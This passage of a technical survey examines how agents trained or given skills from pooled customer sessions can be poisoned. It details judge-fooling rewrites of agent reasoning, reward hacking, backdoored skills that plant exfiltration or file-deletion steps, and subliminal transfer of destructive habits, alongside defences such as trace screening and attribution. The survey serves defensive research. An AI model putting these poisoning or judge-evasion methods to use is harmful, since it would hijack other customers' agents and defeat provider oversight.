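Training sharply lowers the probability of opening the attachment, which leaves more probability for the other tools, and slightly raises the probability of sending the record. At this point, the input to the model being trained contains neither the hint nor the sheet, so the model would learn to send records in response to a refund request alone. The first section described the same result for a trace with the hostile passage deleted. Masking would not help, because the hostile words affect the target even though the model is never trained to predict them.

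Several parts of the design limit this. The judge is told that a successful tool output usually means the action was appropriate, so it may write no hint. The system requests three hints and keeps the one that least changes the model's set of likely tokens, which favours mild corrections. Training does not directly adjust the probability of any token outside the model's top four. But Wang and colleagues give error messages as an example of text that yields good hints, so an attacker who controls a tool could present the false rule as an error message.

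A hostile tenant could type the correction as the user. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the attacker could only vote, so they first had to get the model to write the falsehood. A hint would remove that step, because the tenant's own words could change the target.

### Persuading the judge

An attacker can also attack the judge through text it reads, although the sending tool's confirmation contained no such attack. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) collects experiments on language models that grade other models' work.

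| What the attacker adds | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A short phrase after the text being graded | Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 | Success rate up to about 70% |
| Instructions to the judge | Several open models | 50 to 68% on average |
| Instructions to the judge | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 27 to 44% on average |
| Text optimised against a judge | Mainly open models | 89 to 99% |
| A stock opening such as "Thought process:" instead of an answer | GPT-4o and others | False acceptance up to 80% |

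These numbers come from different tasks, and most of the judges are old models. The averages for instructions also include attacks on the judge's own prompt, which succeeded 15 percentage points more often than attacks in the graded text. Someone who writes a web page or tool output can normally attack only through the graded text. A committee of seven different models reduced the success rate to between 10 and 19%, so an attack that works on one judge often fails against a majority.

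One experiment in the survey tested whether a judge's bad verdicts affect a model trained on them. The attacker could edit only the judge's grading instructions. With the edited instructions, the judge still did well on the usual benchmark, but its accuracy on questions about harmlessness fell by up to 27.9%. When the researchers used the judge's preferences for DPO, the trained model picked up the bias. This is evidence that wrong verdicts can corrupt a model's weights, but not that a tenant can cause those verdicts, because a tenant cannot usually edit a provider's grading instructions.

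An agent's stated reasoning can also mislead a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) took 800 recorded sessions of web agents and rewrote the agent's reasoning for each step, leaving its actions and the screenshots unchanged. In one example, the agent clicked 31 March instead of 30 March, and the rewritten reasoning included a claim that the site had confirmed the correct date. The judge's verdict changed from failure to success.

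Invented progress of this kind added 20 to 30 percentage points to the share of failed sessions that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V wrongly accepted as judges. A more confident tone, without any false claims, added 5 to 10 points. Telling the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the increase from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from about 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

In these tests the researchers did the rewriting. An injection might have a similar effect, though none of these studies tested that. An agent misled by the warranty sheet may explain that it is completing a required verification step. The judge would then read the attacker's claim in the agent's words, even if the provider had removed the sheet from the judge's view.

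A flaw in a judge matters for training only if the model produces the behaviour that exploits it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which flaw a model would exploit first from

exposure = (how often the model produces the pattern) × (how often the judge wrongly accepts it)

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems, with a judge as the only source of reward, learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone correctly predicted that pattern in only 6. The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. When most attempts fail, GRPO gives a large weight to the few that the judge accepts, including fraudulent ones.

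Without help, the model produced at least one of the 14 patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied in only 19 of 174,760 responses, or about 1 in 9,200, so they had to add examples to its earlier training. In the first section's invented figures, agents obeyed hostile text in 100 of a million sessions, or 1 in 10,000. The similar rates might suggest that an outside attacker's behaviour would be too rare for reinforcement learning to pick up.

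But the comparison is loose. The leak is rare across all sessions but common in sessions that contain the hostile text, and the attacker only needs the model to learn it in those sessions. A hostile tenant can also repeat the text as often as it likes, which has the same effect as the examples the researchers added. Lyu and colleagues studied accidental flaws in grading maths answers, not attacks on agents.

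### Checks that pass because the task was done

A better judge would help against persuasion. But if the provider asks only whether the agent completed the customer's task, even a better judge would miss many successful attacks, because the agent does complete the task in them.

*WebTrap* (2026) reports that injected content could divert a browser agent to complete the attacker's goal, then let it return to finish the user's task. The attack worked less often when the attacker's goal needed more complex actions. *SIR* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer and found that most successful attacks occurred in sessions where the agent also completed the user's task.

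*SkillHarm* (2026) measures attacks delivered through skills, the reusable instructions that an agent loads for a kind of task. When an attack succeeded, the agent also completed the user's task in 48.1% of runs for one type of attack and 37.9% for another. A provider that kept only completed tasks would therefore keep roughly two fifths to half of these hijacked sessions, so the first section's invented acceptance rate of 40% was reasonable for this kind of filter. The filter would still remove many hijacked sessions, though some of those may have failed for other reasons, since agents also fail many tasks without any attack.

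Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured what an outcome check misses on a simulated support desk, a setting close to the kettle case. He inserted single faults into correct sessions, so he knew which sessions were bad. A 14-billion-parameter judge was given only the request and the final reply. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty sessions, depending on the type.

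Those detection rates are meaningless because the judge receives only the request and reply. If these are the same in the faulty and the clean session, it flags both at the same rate. Mohammadi recommends subtracting one rate from the other, which here gives zero. When he gave the same model the whole session and told it to check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 clean sessions.

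The faults were not attacks, and the sessions contained no text meant to influence the judge. A provider's choice is harder because a judge given only the request and reply cannot detect the extra call, but showing it every step also exposes it to whatever the attacker wrote there.

### Whose sessions the companies train on

Providers' terms determine who can contribute traces at all. Coding tools mostly distinguish individuals from businesses.

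GitHub excludes sessions in enterprise-owned repositories from training, as well as the business plans mentioned in the first section. It does not train on code stored in private repositories, but it may use the prompts, suggestions and snippets from an individual's Copilot session in one. A passage planted in a private project could therefore still enter a training trace through the session of someone who works on it.

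Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* states that Cursor may use prompts, code and editor actions to train its models when a setting called Privacy Mode is off, but will not when it is on. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, as it stood in November 2026, the setting is on by default for teams, and individuals can switch it on. If the same terms govern the five-hour loop, most of Composer's live rewards probably come from individuals and from teams that have turned the setting off.

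A September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data policies* let consumer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, choose whether Anthropic could train on new or resumed sessions. Anthropic did not train on commercial customers' code or prompts unless those customers had chosen to provide them. Zed, which makes a code editor, has the strictest policy. Its terms rule out training on any customer's data without an explicit opt-in, and according to Zed's *AI Privacy*, the company does not keep prompts or code context by default.

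| Product | Individual users | Business customers |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Used unless the user opts out | Not used |
| Cursor | May be used when Privacy Mode is off | Not used with Privacy Mode on, the default for teams |
| Claude Code (September 2025) | Depends on the user's choice | Not used unless the customer opts in |
| Zed | Not used unless the user opts in | Not used unless the customer opts in |

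Intercom trains its customer-service agent, Fin, on conversations from its business customers. A company could therefore keep its programmers' sessions out of GitHub's training data while its support conversations help train Fin.

A customer who opts out of training can still be exposed to attacks that enter the model through other users' data. GitHub expects training on individual users' sessions to improve its models for all users. A bank on a business plan contributes no training data, yet it may receive a model that learned from free accounts. Its exposure to this attack therefore depends less on its own training setting than on the settings of everyone else who shares the model.

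None of the companies and researchers named in this section reports an attack that passed from one tenant to another through training, but their posts, terms and papers are not incident records, so they don't settle whether one has happened. A provider might also fail to notice such an attack. Cursor found the problem with clarifying questions because the editing rate fell across its users, but a model that sent out a record only after reading one kind of document would leave that rate unchanged.

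## Poisoning shared skill libraries through ordinary user sessions, 2026

Cursor and OpenClaw-RL use live sessions to update a model's weights. A provider can also learn from its customers' sessions without training the model, by having a language model read them and write the procedures that worked into skills. Skills are reusable instructions, sometimes with scripts, that agents choose from a catalogue and load for tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or handling a refund. Unlike memory confined to one user, a skill in a shared library can spread a false instruction to every customer whose agent loads it.

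### From pooled sessions to a shared skill

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, describe a system of this kind that they built at Alibaba for OpenClaw and similar agents. They write the update as

S′ = Φ(S, T)

where S is the current set of skills, T is the pool of sessions from all users, and S′ is the new set that every agent receives. Φ stands for the whole update procedure. A language model called the evolver does most of the work.

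The system records each session in full, including tool calls, errors and the user's replies, and groups the sessions by the skills they used. For each skill, the evolver compares successful sessions with failed ones. It refines the skill, creates a new one, or skips the update if the evidence is weak. At night, the system runs the old and new versions on that day's tasks in idle user environments, and a model compares the results. If the new version does better, all agents get it the next day. Ma and colleagues ran this cycle for six days with eight simulated users.

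Suppose the kettle shop and the travel agency both use such a system, and several of the shop's refund sessions contain the step that sends the account record away. The evolver might add this step to the refund skill as part of a proper refund. The next day, the travel agency's agent would load that skill before handling a refund. Unlike an attack through the weights, this needs no hostile text in the travel agency's sessions, because the skill itself contains the attacker's instruction.

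The night-time test might not stop this. It compares task success and stability, so an extra call that leaves the refund intact would probably not count against the new version. The system rejects updates that bring no improvement, so it would reject a harmful step on its own. But the evolver could put the harmful step and a useful correction into the same update, which would then pass because of the correction.

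### Four attacks, May to November

In May 2026, Wang, Lou and colleagues attacked agents that write their own rules after reflecting on past sessions (*OEP*). The attacker had only a user's access and submitted ten invented cases in conversation. In the travel cases, trips ended in disaster because the agent had not checked the weather before booking. The agent concluded that it must always check the weather before booking, and later did so for a flight to an indoor business meeting. After a similar set of medical cases, the agent learned to prefer the most dangerous diagnosis on the list, and chose dengue for a patient who had chikungunya.

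The attack made a GPT-4o agent fail 59% of the later maths questions and 52% of the later medical questions that it would otherwise have got right. It also added needless steps to 72% of tool tasks. In a test of OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, with a skill that rewrote itself from experience, maths accuracy fell from 98.9% to 28.6%. The attack relies on a memory that affects other sessions, but the experiments tested individual agents, not an agent shared by several customers.

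*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the first of two August papers, targeted SkillClaw. The researchers assumed an attacker with one or more ordinary accounts who could read the public skills but not the evolver's instructions or other users' sessions. The attacker contributed 3 of the 30 sessions in a batch. Each was based on a real spreadsheet task that had succeeded, rewritten so that a harmful step appeared to overcome an obstacle. These steps included sending out sensitive data, deleting source files, switching to the attacker's source of software packages, and turning off security checks. The researchers used harmless placeholders and never carried out the actions.

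On SkillClaw, the new skill contained the harmful instruction in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%). The rate ranged from 70% with GPT-5.4 as the evolver to 100% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and one version of Qwen3.5. The same attack succeeded in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%) on Trace2Skill, a system that analyses each trace separately before merging the lessons. Chen and colleagues had switched off SkillClaw's optional checks on session quality and on finished skills, so the 91% is the rate without those checks. Their attacker also rewrote the session records, which a customer cannot do if the provider keeps the logs. But SkillClaw's users run their own agents, so some could perhaps edit a record before it leaves their machine.

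Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) removed that advantage in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*. Their attacker could only submit tasks and read the replies. In tasks that contained a trigger, the attacker included examples of when to take an extra action and when not to. The attacker also asked the agent to state the rule before applying it, so the agent wrote the attacker's rule into the trace. Each batch held 40 sessions, 20 of them with the trigger. The researchers then tested the new skill on fresh tasks that contained the trigger but neither the examples nor the rule.

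The attack counted as a success only if the agent solved the task correctly and also took the attacker's action. It succeeded 45.6% of the time on the SkillOpt system and 51.1% on Trace2Skill. These rates understate the attack's effect because the tasks were hard. With SkillOpt, the agent solved only 50.0% of the triggered tasks, and it took the attacker's action in about nine tenths of those (45.6/50.0). Writing the rule directly into the skill succeeded 51.7% of the time, only slightly more often than planting it through sessions.

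*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) uses a language model to improve the poisoned tasks automatically. The attack, BadEvolve, adds 20 tasks to the 40 or 50 that the agent learns from. It tests each draft on a copy of the target system, identifies where the attack failed, and revises the wording. Across four systems and three benchmarks, the agent showed the attacker's chosen behaviour in 79.6% of triggered tasks on average, compared with 37.6% for the method of Luo and colleagues. The attacker knows how the target system learns, can see the ordinary tasks it learns from, and writes the reference answers for the poisoned ones. A customer of a commercial service would rarely have all of this knowledge and access.

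| Attack | What the attacker can do | Systems | Contribution | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, May | Talk to the agent as a user | Two agents with memory, and OpenClaw with a self-updating skill | 10 cases | A later task fails or takes extra steps | 52 to 72% with GPT-4o |
| Chen and colleagues, August | Contribute rewritten sessions | SkillClaw, Trace2Skill | 3 of 30 sessions | The new skill contains the harmful instruction | 91.0% and 61.5% |
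| Luo and colleagues, August | Submit tasks | SkillOpt, Trace2Skill | 20 of 40 sessions | A later task is correct and includes the attacker's action | 45.6% and 51.1% |
| Lin and colleagues, November | Add tasks with reference answers | Trace2Skill, SkillOpt, SkillGrad, A-Evolve | 20 tasks added to 40 or 50 | The attacker's behaviour appears in a later task | 79.6% on average |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the attacks, because each study counted something different. The results are also mixed on whether better models are safer. GPT-4o was about twice as vulnerable as the smaller GPT-4o-mini in the maths and tool tests by Wang and colleagues, and GPT-5.5 was among the most vulnerable models in the query-only attack. But GPT-5.4 resisted the attack on SkillClaw better than the other five evolvers.

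### Why the evolver believes a repeated pattern

An evolver has to separate useful lessons from coincidences. If one agent renamed a file before a task succeeded, the renaming was probably irrelevant, but if ten agents did so and all succeeded, it may belong in the skill. SkillClaw's evolver skips an update when the evidence is weak. This protects the library against odd events, but an attacker can infer that a malicious update needs evidence that looks strong.

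Chen and colleagues measured this directly, using batches of 30 sessions and varying how many came from the attacker.

| Attacker's sessions | Total sessions | Trials in which the skill adopted the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 of 5 |

A second session raised the success rate from 20% to 84%. Adding 70 honest sessions to the pool lowered the rate only from 100% to 88%. This resembles the training experiments in which the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. However, there were few trials, and a pool of 100 sessions is tiny compared with a commercial provider's.

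The attacker may not need duplicate accounts. If three unrelated shoppers download the same false warranty sheet, their sessions will contain the same extra step, and the evolver may count this as independent confirmation. Limits on each tenant's contribution would not help if the shoppers used different shops.

The attack also works more reliably when the harmful step looks like the reason for the result. When Chen and colleagues inserted the step at a single point without linking it to the outcome, the skill adopted it in 8 of 25 trials. The skill adopted it in 11 of 25 when pieces of it were scattered across sessions, and in all 25 when it was presented as what made the task succeed. What looks like a reason depends on the system. Trace2Skill received failed sessions and looked for whatever would have prevented the failure. Turning off security checks seldom looked like a fix, so that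 instruction was adopted in only 19% of trials, compared with 97% in SkillClaw.

The query-only attack also succeeded more often when the attacker spread the rule over different tasks (51.7%) than when they repeated it on one task (36.9%). An evolver is meant to find general rules, and a rule that works on many tasks looks general.

Besides repetition, an attacker can persuade a model that a lesson matters by describing terrible consequences. In the maths tests by Wang and colleagues, the agent adopted a harmful rule 77% of the time when the cases described such consequences, but only 19% of the time when they contained just the problem and its solution. The attack was weak when ordinary cases made up most of what the agent reflected on, and strongest when every case came from the attacker. The attacker's method did not apply in the ordinary cases, so they gave the agent evidence against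 a general rule. For the kettle shop, sessions in which an agent ignored the warranty sheet and completed the refund might provide similar evidence, although neither August paper tested this.

### A poisoned skill and a harmful act

A false instruction in a skill does no damage until an agent acts on it. Lin and colleagues divide the path into four stages, which give

P(attack succeeds) = P(written) × P(loaded | written) × P(followed | loaded) × P(effect | followed)

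The attack works only if the evolver writes the rule into a skill, the agent loads that skill for the task and follows the rule, and following the rule produces the result the attacker wanted.

The attack can fail at any of these stages. In one run, an agent followed the poisoned instruction while learning, but the evolver found nothing to correct and left the rule out of the skill. In another, the evolver wrote the rule into a skill for answering questions about tables, but the agent then answered such a question without loading any skill. In a third, the agent loaded the poisoned skill but did not follow the rule. A change that helps the attack at one stage can also hurt it at another. A revised set of poisoned tasks raised the share of runs in which the evolver wrote the rule from 40% to 80%, but the agent then never loaded the skill that contained it, so the chance of success was zero.

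The 91% on SkillClaw measures only the first factor. Chen and colleagues inspected only the text of the new skills, so they did not measure how often another user's agent would have sent out data or deleted a file. The agent might have refused, or a permission check might have blocked the call.

The studies of the query-only attack and BadEvolve measured all four stages together. But the query-only tests used harmless stand-ins, such as an extra line in the answer or a value in a spreadsheet cell, and an agent may add a line more readily than send a customer's record to a stranger. One version of BadEvolve made the agent give wrong answers. It spoiled 80.0% of the answers that an agent running on Kimi-K2.5 would otherwise have got right, and 54.1% for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In both studies, the researchers themselves put the trigger into the test tasks, and no separate customers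 took part. The harmful steps planted in SkillClaw need no trigger beyond an ordinary spreadsheet task, which would make them more dangerous on a shared service if agents followed them.

One experiment poisoned a library designed for many users, and others made agents act on poisoned skills. None of the four showed one user's sessions poisoning a shared skill that then led a second user's agent to do harm.

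### When an honest user's rule misleads someone else

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) measured effects on a later user. The agents in the study shared stored records or a conversation history instead of skills, and every user was honest. In one test, a workplace chat agent told a user that the #general channel was only for official announcements, and the user accepted this. A later user asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members. That was #general, but the agent posted it in #random.

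The other tests used an agent that writes code to query two hospital databases, eICU and MIMIC-III. It stores past questions and solutions and reuses them for similar questions. One user might define "last year" as the past 12 months, and the agent would apply that definition to a question from another user who meant the calendar year. Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions and paired them with related tasks that the agent completed correctly without the conventions.

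They also tested a defence that cleans each record before the agent stores it. A language model rewrites the record to keep the task, the facts and the useful steps, and removes personal preferences, special definitions and local habits. If the model cannot separate the two, the agent stores nothing.

| What users shared | Later tasks affected | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace conversation history | 57% | 6% |
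| Stored solutions, eICU | 71% | 33% |
| Stored solutions, MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |

The rates in ordinary use would be lower because the researchers chose later tasks that the convention could affect. Cleaning worked well on conversations, where deleting the sentence that stated the convention was enough to remove it. The hospital records also contained code, which the cleaner left largely intact. It might delete a sentence about rounding costs to the nearest whole number but leave the rounding command, which the agent would copy into its next solution. Skills can include scripts, so a cleaner that checks only their prose could miss an instruction in the same way.

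Many of these errors would be hard for the later user to notice. On eICU without the defence, the agent gave a wrong answer in 98% of the failures and no answer in the other 2%.

A filter for malicious content would find nothing malicious in these records. Wang and colleagues deliberately exploited the same weakness, using cases with no malicious instructions. On the maths questions, screening by a language model for harmful or illogical content reduced their attack's success rate from 59% to 40%, but reduced the success rates of four other attacks to below 15%.

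### Skills compared with weights

| | Poisoned skill | Poisoned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Customers whose agents load the skill | Any customer of the model whose sessions contain something close to the trigger |
| What a person can read | The instruction itself, and the edit that added it | Only the model's behaviour |
| How to undo it | Delete the instruction or restore an earlier version of the skill | Restore an earlier model, or retrain without the bad traces |

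Being able to read a skill's text helps only if someone reads it and recognises the problem. That is hard because an evolver condenses several suspicious sessions into one tidy sentence of advice. When Lin and colleagues examined skills that made agents give wrong answers, the harmful rule looked like a normal problem-solving step. Checking who wrote the file does not help either, because the provider's own evolver wrote it.

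Deleting a poisoned sentence from a skill is much easier than retraining a model, provided the operator knows which sentence to delete. Ordinary updates do not reliably remove it. After five further updates from honest sessions, the query-only attack on SkillOpt still succeeded between 42% and 47% of the time. A deleted rule could also come back, because agents that followed the poisoned skill will have left sessions that repeat the harmful step. If those sessions stay in the pool, the evolver may learn the rule from them again. Chen and colleagues describe this risk, but they ran only one update and did not measure it.

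The number of sessions needed to poison a skill does not reliably predict the number needed to poison a model's weights. An evolver can read three sessions and write a rule that the next agent follows in full. Training changes probabilities in small steps, and in the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues it took far more than three poisoned samples. The skill studies also did not test how long a behaviour would last in the weights, because their models' weights did not change.

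They are more informative about the decisions a provider makes before training. A language model that selects traces for training makes much the same judgment as the evolver, which is whether the agent's steps led to a good result. It may therefore also accept a harmful step that looks like the cause of success. The judge that writes hints in OpenClaw-RL is an even closer parallel, but it works from a single action and what followed, so a hostile message could affect an update without recurring.

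A poisoned skill could also supply the traces for an attack on the shared model's weights. Any customer's agent that followed the skill would produce sessions containing the harmful step, even if that customer never encountered the attacker's text. If the provider later trained its shared model on those sessions, a few hostile contributions could put thousands of hijacked traces into the training data. Chen and colleagues make no claims about systems that combine skills with model training, and the tests of the other three attacks did not cover this route either.

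## Screening traces before training

A provider can check its stored traces for attacks and remove the bad ones before training. Unlike a guardrail on a live agent, this check doesn't keep a customer waiting, and it can cover the whole session, including how it ended. To decide how to treat a trace, the provider has to establish whether it contains hostile text, whether the agent acted on that text, and at which step.

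| What happened | In the kettle case | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read no hostile text | The warranty sheet contains only ordinary terms | Keep the trace |
| The agent read hostile text but did not follow it | The agent looks up the order and refunds £40 | Keep the trace, with the hostile text masked from the loss |
| The agent followed hostile text | The agent also sends out the account record | Discard the trace, or keep only the steps before the harmful call |

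A screen that checks only for hostile text would remove sessions in which the agent ignored the text as well as those in which it obeyed. In the first section's invented figures, agents ignored hostile text in 900 sessions and obeyed it in 100. If the screen removed 90% of both, 90 good demonstrations and 10 hijacked traces would remain, still a ratio of nine to one. If it instead removed 90% of the hijacked traces and none of the good demonstrations, 900 good demonstrations and 10 hijacked traces would remain.

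Knowing which call was harmful lets a provider end the trace just before it and still train on the order lookup. The provider could instead mask only the harmful call and keep the refund that follows, but the model would then learn to carry on normally after a leak. In preference tuning, the provider could use the harmful call as the rejected response and pair it with a correct one. These options follow from how the losses work, but they still need testing.

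### A dataset with a label on every step

Earlier collections of agent traces mostly labelled whole sessions safe or unsafe, and counted resisted attacks as safe. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), released in September 2026, contains 12,536 traces and labels each of their 71,024 steps. A step is labelled benign, an injection point (the agent reads hostile text that it will obey), hijacked, or a failed injection (the agent reads hostile text and refuses it). The set has 4,000 ordinary traces, 5,536 successful attacks, 1,500 failed attacks and 1,500 harmless traces that resemble attacks. One of these harmless traces includes an emailed request to send a document to the company's own audit address.

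Llama-3.3-70B generated each of these traces in a single call, following rules for that type of trace. It produced the agent's thoughts, the tool outputs and the labels, so none of the traces records an attack on a working agent. A program then rejected about a fifth of the candidates, mostly for using tools that did not exist in the scenario. A manual check of 1,200 traces found 99.6% correctly labelled.

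The researchers also asked the same Llama model to review every finished trace. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless look-alikes, typically because they contained suspicious content. The model was checking dataset quality, so this was not a fair test of a purpose-built detector. Still, a provider that screened traces using a model with similarly loose instructions could discard most of its honest sessions about audits, invoices and password changes.

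Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained only one detector, which they deliberately kept crude. It used six features, such as the number of steps, whether a call had a recipient outside the user's organisation, and the number of suspicious words. It found 55.4% of the successful attacks, but the rate depended heavily on the type of attack.

| Type of trace | Share flagged as a successful attack |
|---|---|
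| Attack: every later step hijacked | 88.0% |
| Attack: one hijacked step among normal ones | 23.1% |
| Attack: one or two hijacked steps, then the agent notices and recovers | 8.2% |
| Failed attack | 18.7% |
| Harmless look-alike | 11.6% |
| Ordinary session | 10.5% |

The kettle trace is closest to the second row, since the agent makes one harmful call and then finishes the refund. In traces where the agent recovers, it eventually explains what was wrong, so a screen could misclassify the session as successful resistance and keep the hijacked steps. The detector also flagged failed attacks nearly twice as often as ordinary sessions, so the provider would lose some of its most useful examples.

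A detector that follows the order of events should do better, but a high score on this dataset could be misleading. In four of the five subject areas, most of the fictional users and their contacts appear in only one type of trace. Pinjari and Saint-Germain built a lookup table that recorded which people appeared in each type. It separated attacks from other traces with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for always guessing "no attack". One made-up web domain also appears in 28.9% of the hostile passages. The researchers recommend hiding names and addresses, or testing only on people who do not appear in the training data. Neither measure would show how well a detector works on real sessions or on traces from a different model.

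### One hijacked trace in ten thousand

When the crude detector flagged a trace, it was right 77.8% of the time, but 44% of the test traces were attacks. On a real service, attacks would probably be far rarer. As an invented example, suppose a provider has 1,000,000 traces, of which 100 are hijacked, and a much better screen that detects 90% of hijacked traces and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

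| | Hijacked | Not hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| All traces | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |

The share of flagged traces that are really hijacked is

p·d / ( p·d + (1 − p)·f )

where p is the share of all traces that are hijacked, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here it is 90/10,089, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would read roughly 112 flagged traces for each hijacked one. At five minutes per trace, reviewing all of them would take about 840 hours.

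The provider can skip the review and discard everything the screen flags. A 1% false-alarm rate would interrupt about 10,000 honest sessions on a live service, but before training it would only remove 1% of the data. That loss is usually acceptable if the provider has plenty of similar sessions and the false alarms are spread evenly among them.

Losing 1% of sessions to false alarms is less acceptable if the false alarms fall mostly on one kind of work. Suppose 5,000 of the sessions involve sending a record to an outside insurer at the customer's request, and the screen flags 4,000 of them. These false alarms still fit within the 1% total, but the model loses 80% of its examples of that task. The provider should therefore measure losses by task and by tenant as well as overall.

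A second screen could reduce the number of honest traces discarded. If it had the same error rates as the first, its errors were independent of the first's, and the provider discarded only traces that both screens flagged, the number of discarded traces would fall from 10,089 to about 181. But the number of hijacked traces left in the data would rise from 10 to 19.

If a screen catches 90% of 100 hijacked traces, the ten it misses are fewer than the 80 to 225 poisoned samples at which Boisvert and colleagues began to see effects. But 90% is optimistic, since the best guardrail in their tests caught 69% of the hijacked web samples and a far smaller share of those in customer service. If all 100 traces contain the same warranty sheet, a screen that doesn't recognize the sheet's wording as an attack could miss every one. And if a hostile tenant contributed 1,000 hijacked traces, even 90% detection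 would leave 100, the number of directly poisoned samples that gave a 97% success rate in the customer-service experiment.

### Which passage caused the action

Once a provider knows that a call was harmful, it can look for the text that led to it. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) does this with attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of a later one. The method divides the context into passages and scores each by the attention weights on its tokens while the model produced the output.

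A plain average over all the words in a passage works poorly because only a few tokens receive meaningful attention. AttnTrace therefore uses only the five tokens in each passage with the highest weights. Several hostile passages with the same aim can also divide the attention between them, which makes each look less important. To reduce this effect, AttnTrace repeats the measurement on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages. The final score of passage C is

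score(C) = (1/30) · Σ_b e_b(C)

where e_b(C) is the average attention on the passage's top five tokens in selection b, or zero if the passage was left out of it.

The table compares AttnTrace with TracLLM, an earlier method that removes passages and measures how the output's probability changes. Precision is the share of flagged passages that were hostile, and recall is the share of hostile passages that the method flagged. Both methods ran on Llama-3.1-8B.

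| Attack and method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions, AttnTrace | 96–99% | 78–85% | 19–44 |
| Injected instructions, TracLLM | 94–98% | 77–84% | 359–645 |
| False documents, AttnTrace | 89–96% | 89–96% | 6–9 |
| False documents, TracLLM | 78–89% | 79–89% | 96–144 |

Wang and colleagues also used AttnTrace on a research paper that contained a hidden instruction to write a positive review. It found the passage with the instruction among 18,350 words in 36 seconds. The software that converted the PDF to text had kept the hidden instruction, as expected from the results on web pages.

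AttnTrace cannot find hijacked traces by itself, because it always selects a fixed number of passages, five in most of these tests, even when the trace is clean. In a separate test, the researchers used it to select three passages and passed only those to a detector called DataSentinel. On its own, DataSentinel had flagged every long context, clean or not. With AttnTrace, its false-alarm rate fell to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type. In the invented example, a 6% false-alarm rate would mean discarding about 60,000 clean traces.

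Attribution is also better used late because it is slow. At 20 seconds per output, checking one action in each of a million traces would take about 5,600 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 56 hours for the 10,089 flagged traces.

AttnTrace links one output to the text behind it, but an attack may involve several calls. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the whole chain, starting from a call that someone has already identified as suspicious. In the kettle case, this would be the call that sent out the account record. AgentTracer takes the part of the log between the shopper's request and that call, and uses the agent's recorded reasoning to link each call to the content that prompted it. It then works out which actions, targets and conditions the request authorises. A refund request covers reading the attachment and looking up the order, but not sending the record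 to a stranger. AgentTracer would mark the call that sent it as unauthorised and follow the link back to the warranty sheet.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 successful attacks, mixed into logs with 9,000 ordinary tool calls. In 94.2% of cases, it found the exact line where the hostile text entered, and on average 93.6% of the calls in its reconstructed chains belonged to the attack. In a smaller comparison of 100 attacks, it located the entry line 94% of the time, against 76% for the best earlier method and 70% for Codex, a general coding agent that read the logs directly. They report time and token use only in relative terms: having a model read the full history, instead of the relevant part, took 31% more time and 51% more tokens.

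These figures also depend on someone pointing out the suspicious call. In 100 clean sessions, the authorisation check wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%), so up to 13% of those sessions could contain a false mark. However, AgentTracer blames an injection only if it can trace the marked steps back to outside content. It may be less able to detect false facts. If a customer asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, AgentTracer allows the file to supply the amount, so it would probably accept a false amount.

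### When clean traces carry a bad habit

Screens and attribution methods look for hostile text or a harmful action in the trace. A model that has already learned a harmful habit may also pass it on through traces that contain neither. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher model that has a hidden preference but writes only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers can still acquire the preference.

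In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested this with agents. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks until it tended to delete files and accounts. This model then wrote 400 plans for 60 safe tasks, such as recording the results of a test. The researchers removed every plan that contained a word such as "delete", "purge" or "clean", or that named a destructive tool. They trained a fresh copy of the original Llama model on the remaining plans and gave it 100 tasks in which deletion was possible but not required.

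They ran the experiment three times and added two controls. In one, the teacher had learned random harmless tasks. In the other, it had learned the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions, such as archiving instead of deleting. The table shows how often each model's first action was destructive, both in a one-step plan and in a simulation where it could investigate before acting. The last column shows how often the simulation ended with something destroyed.

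| Model | One-step plan | Simulation | Something destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

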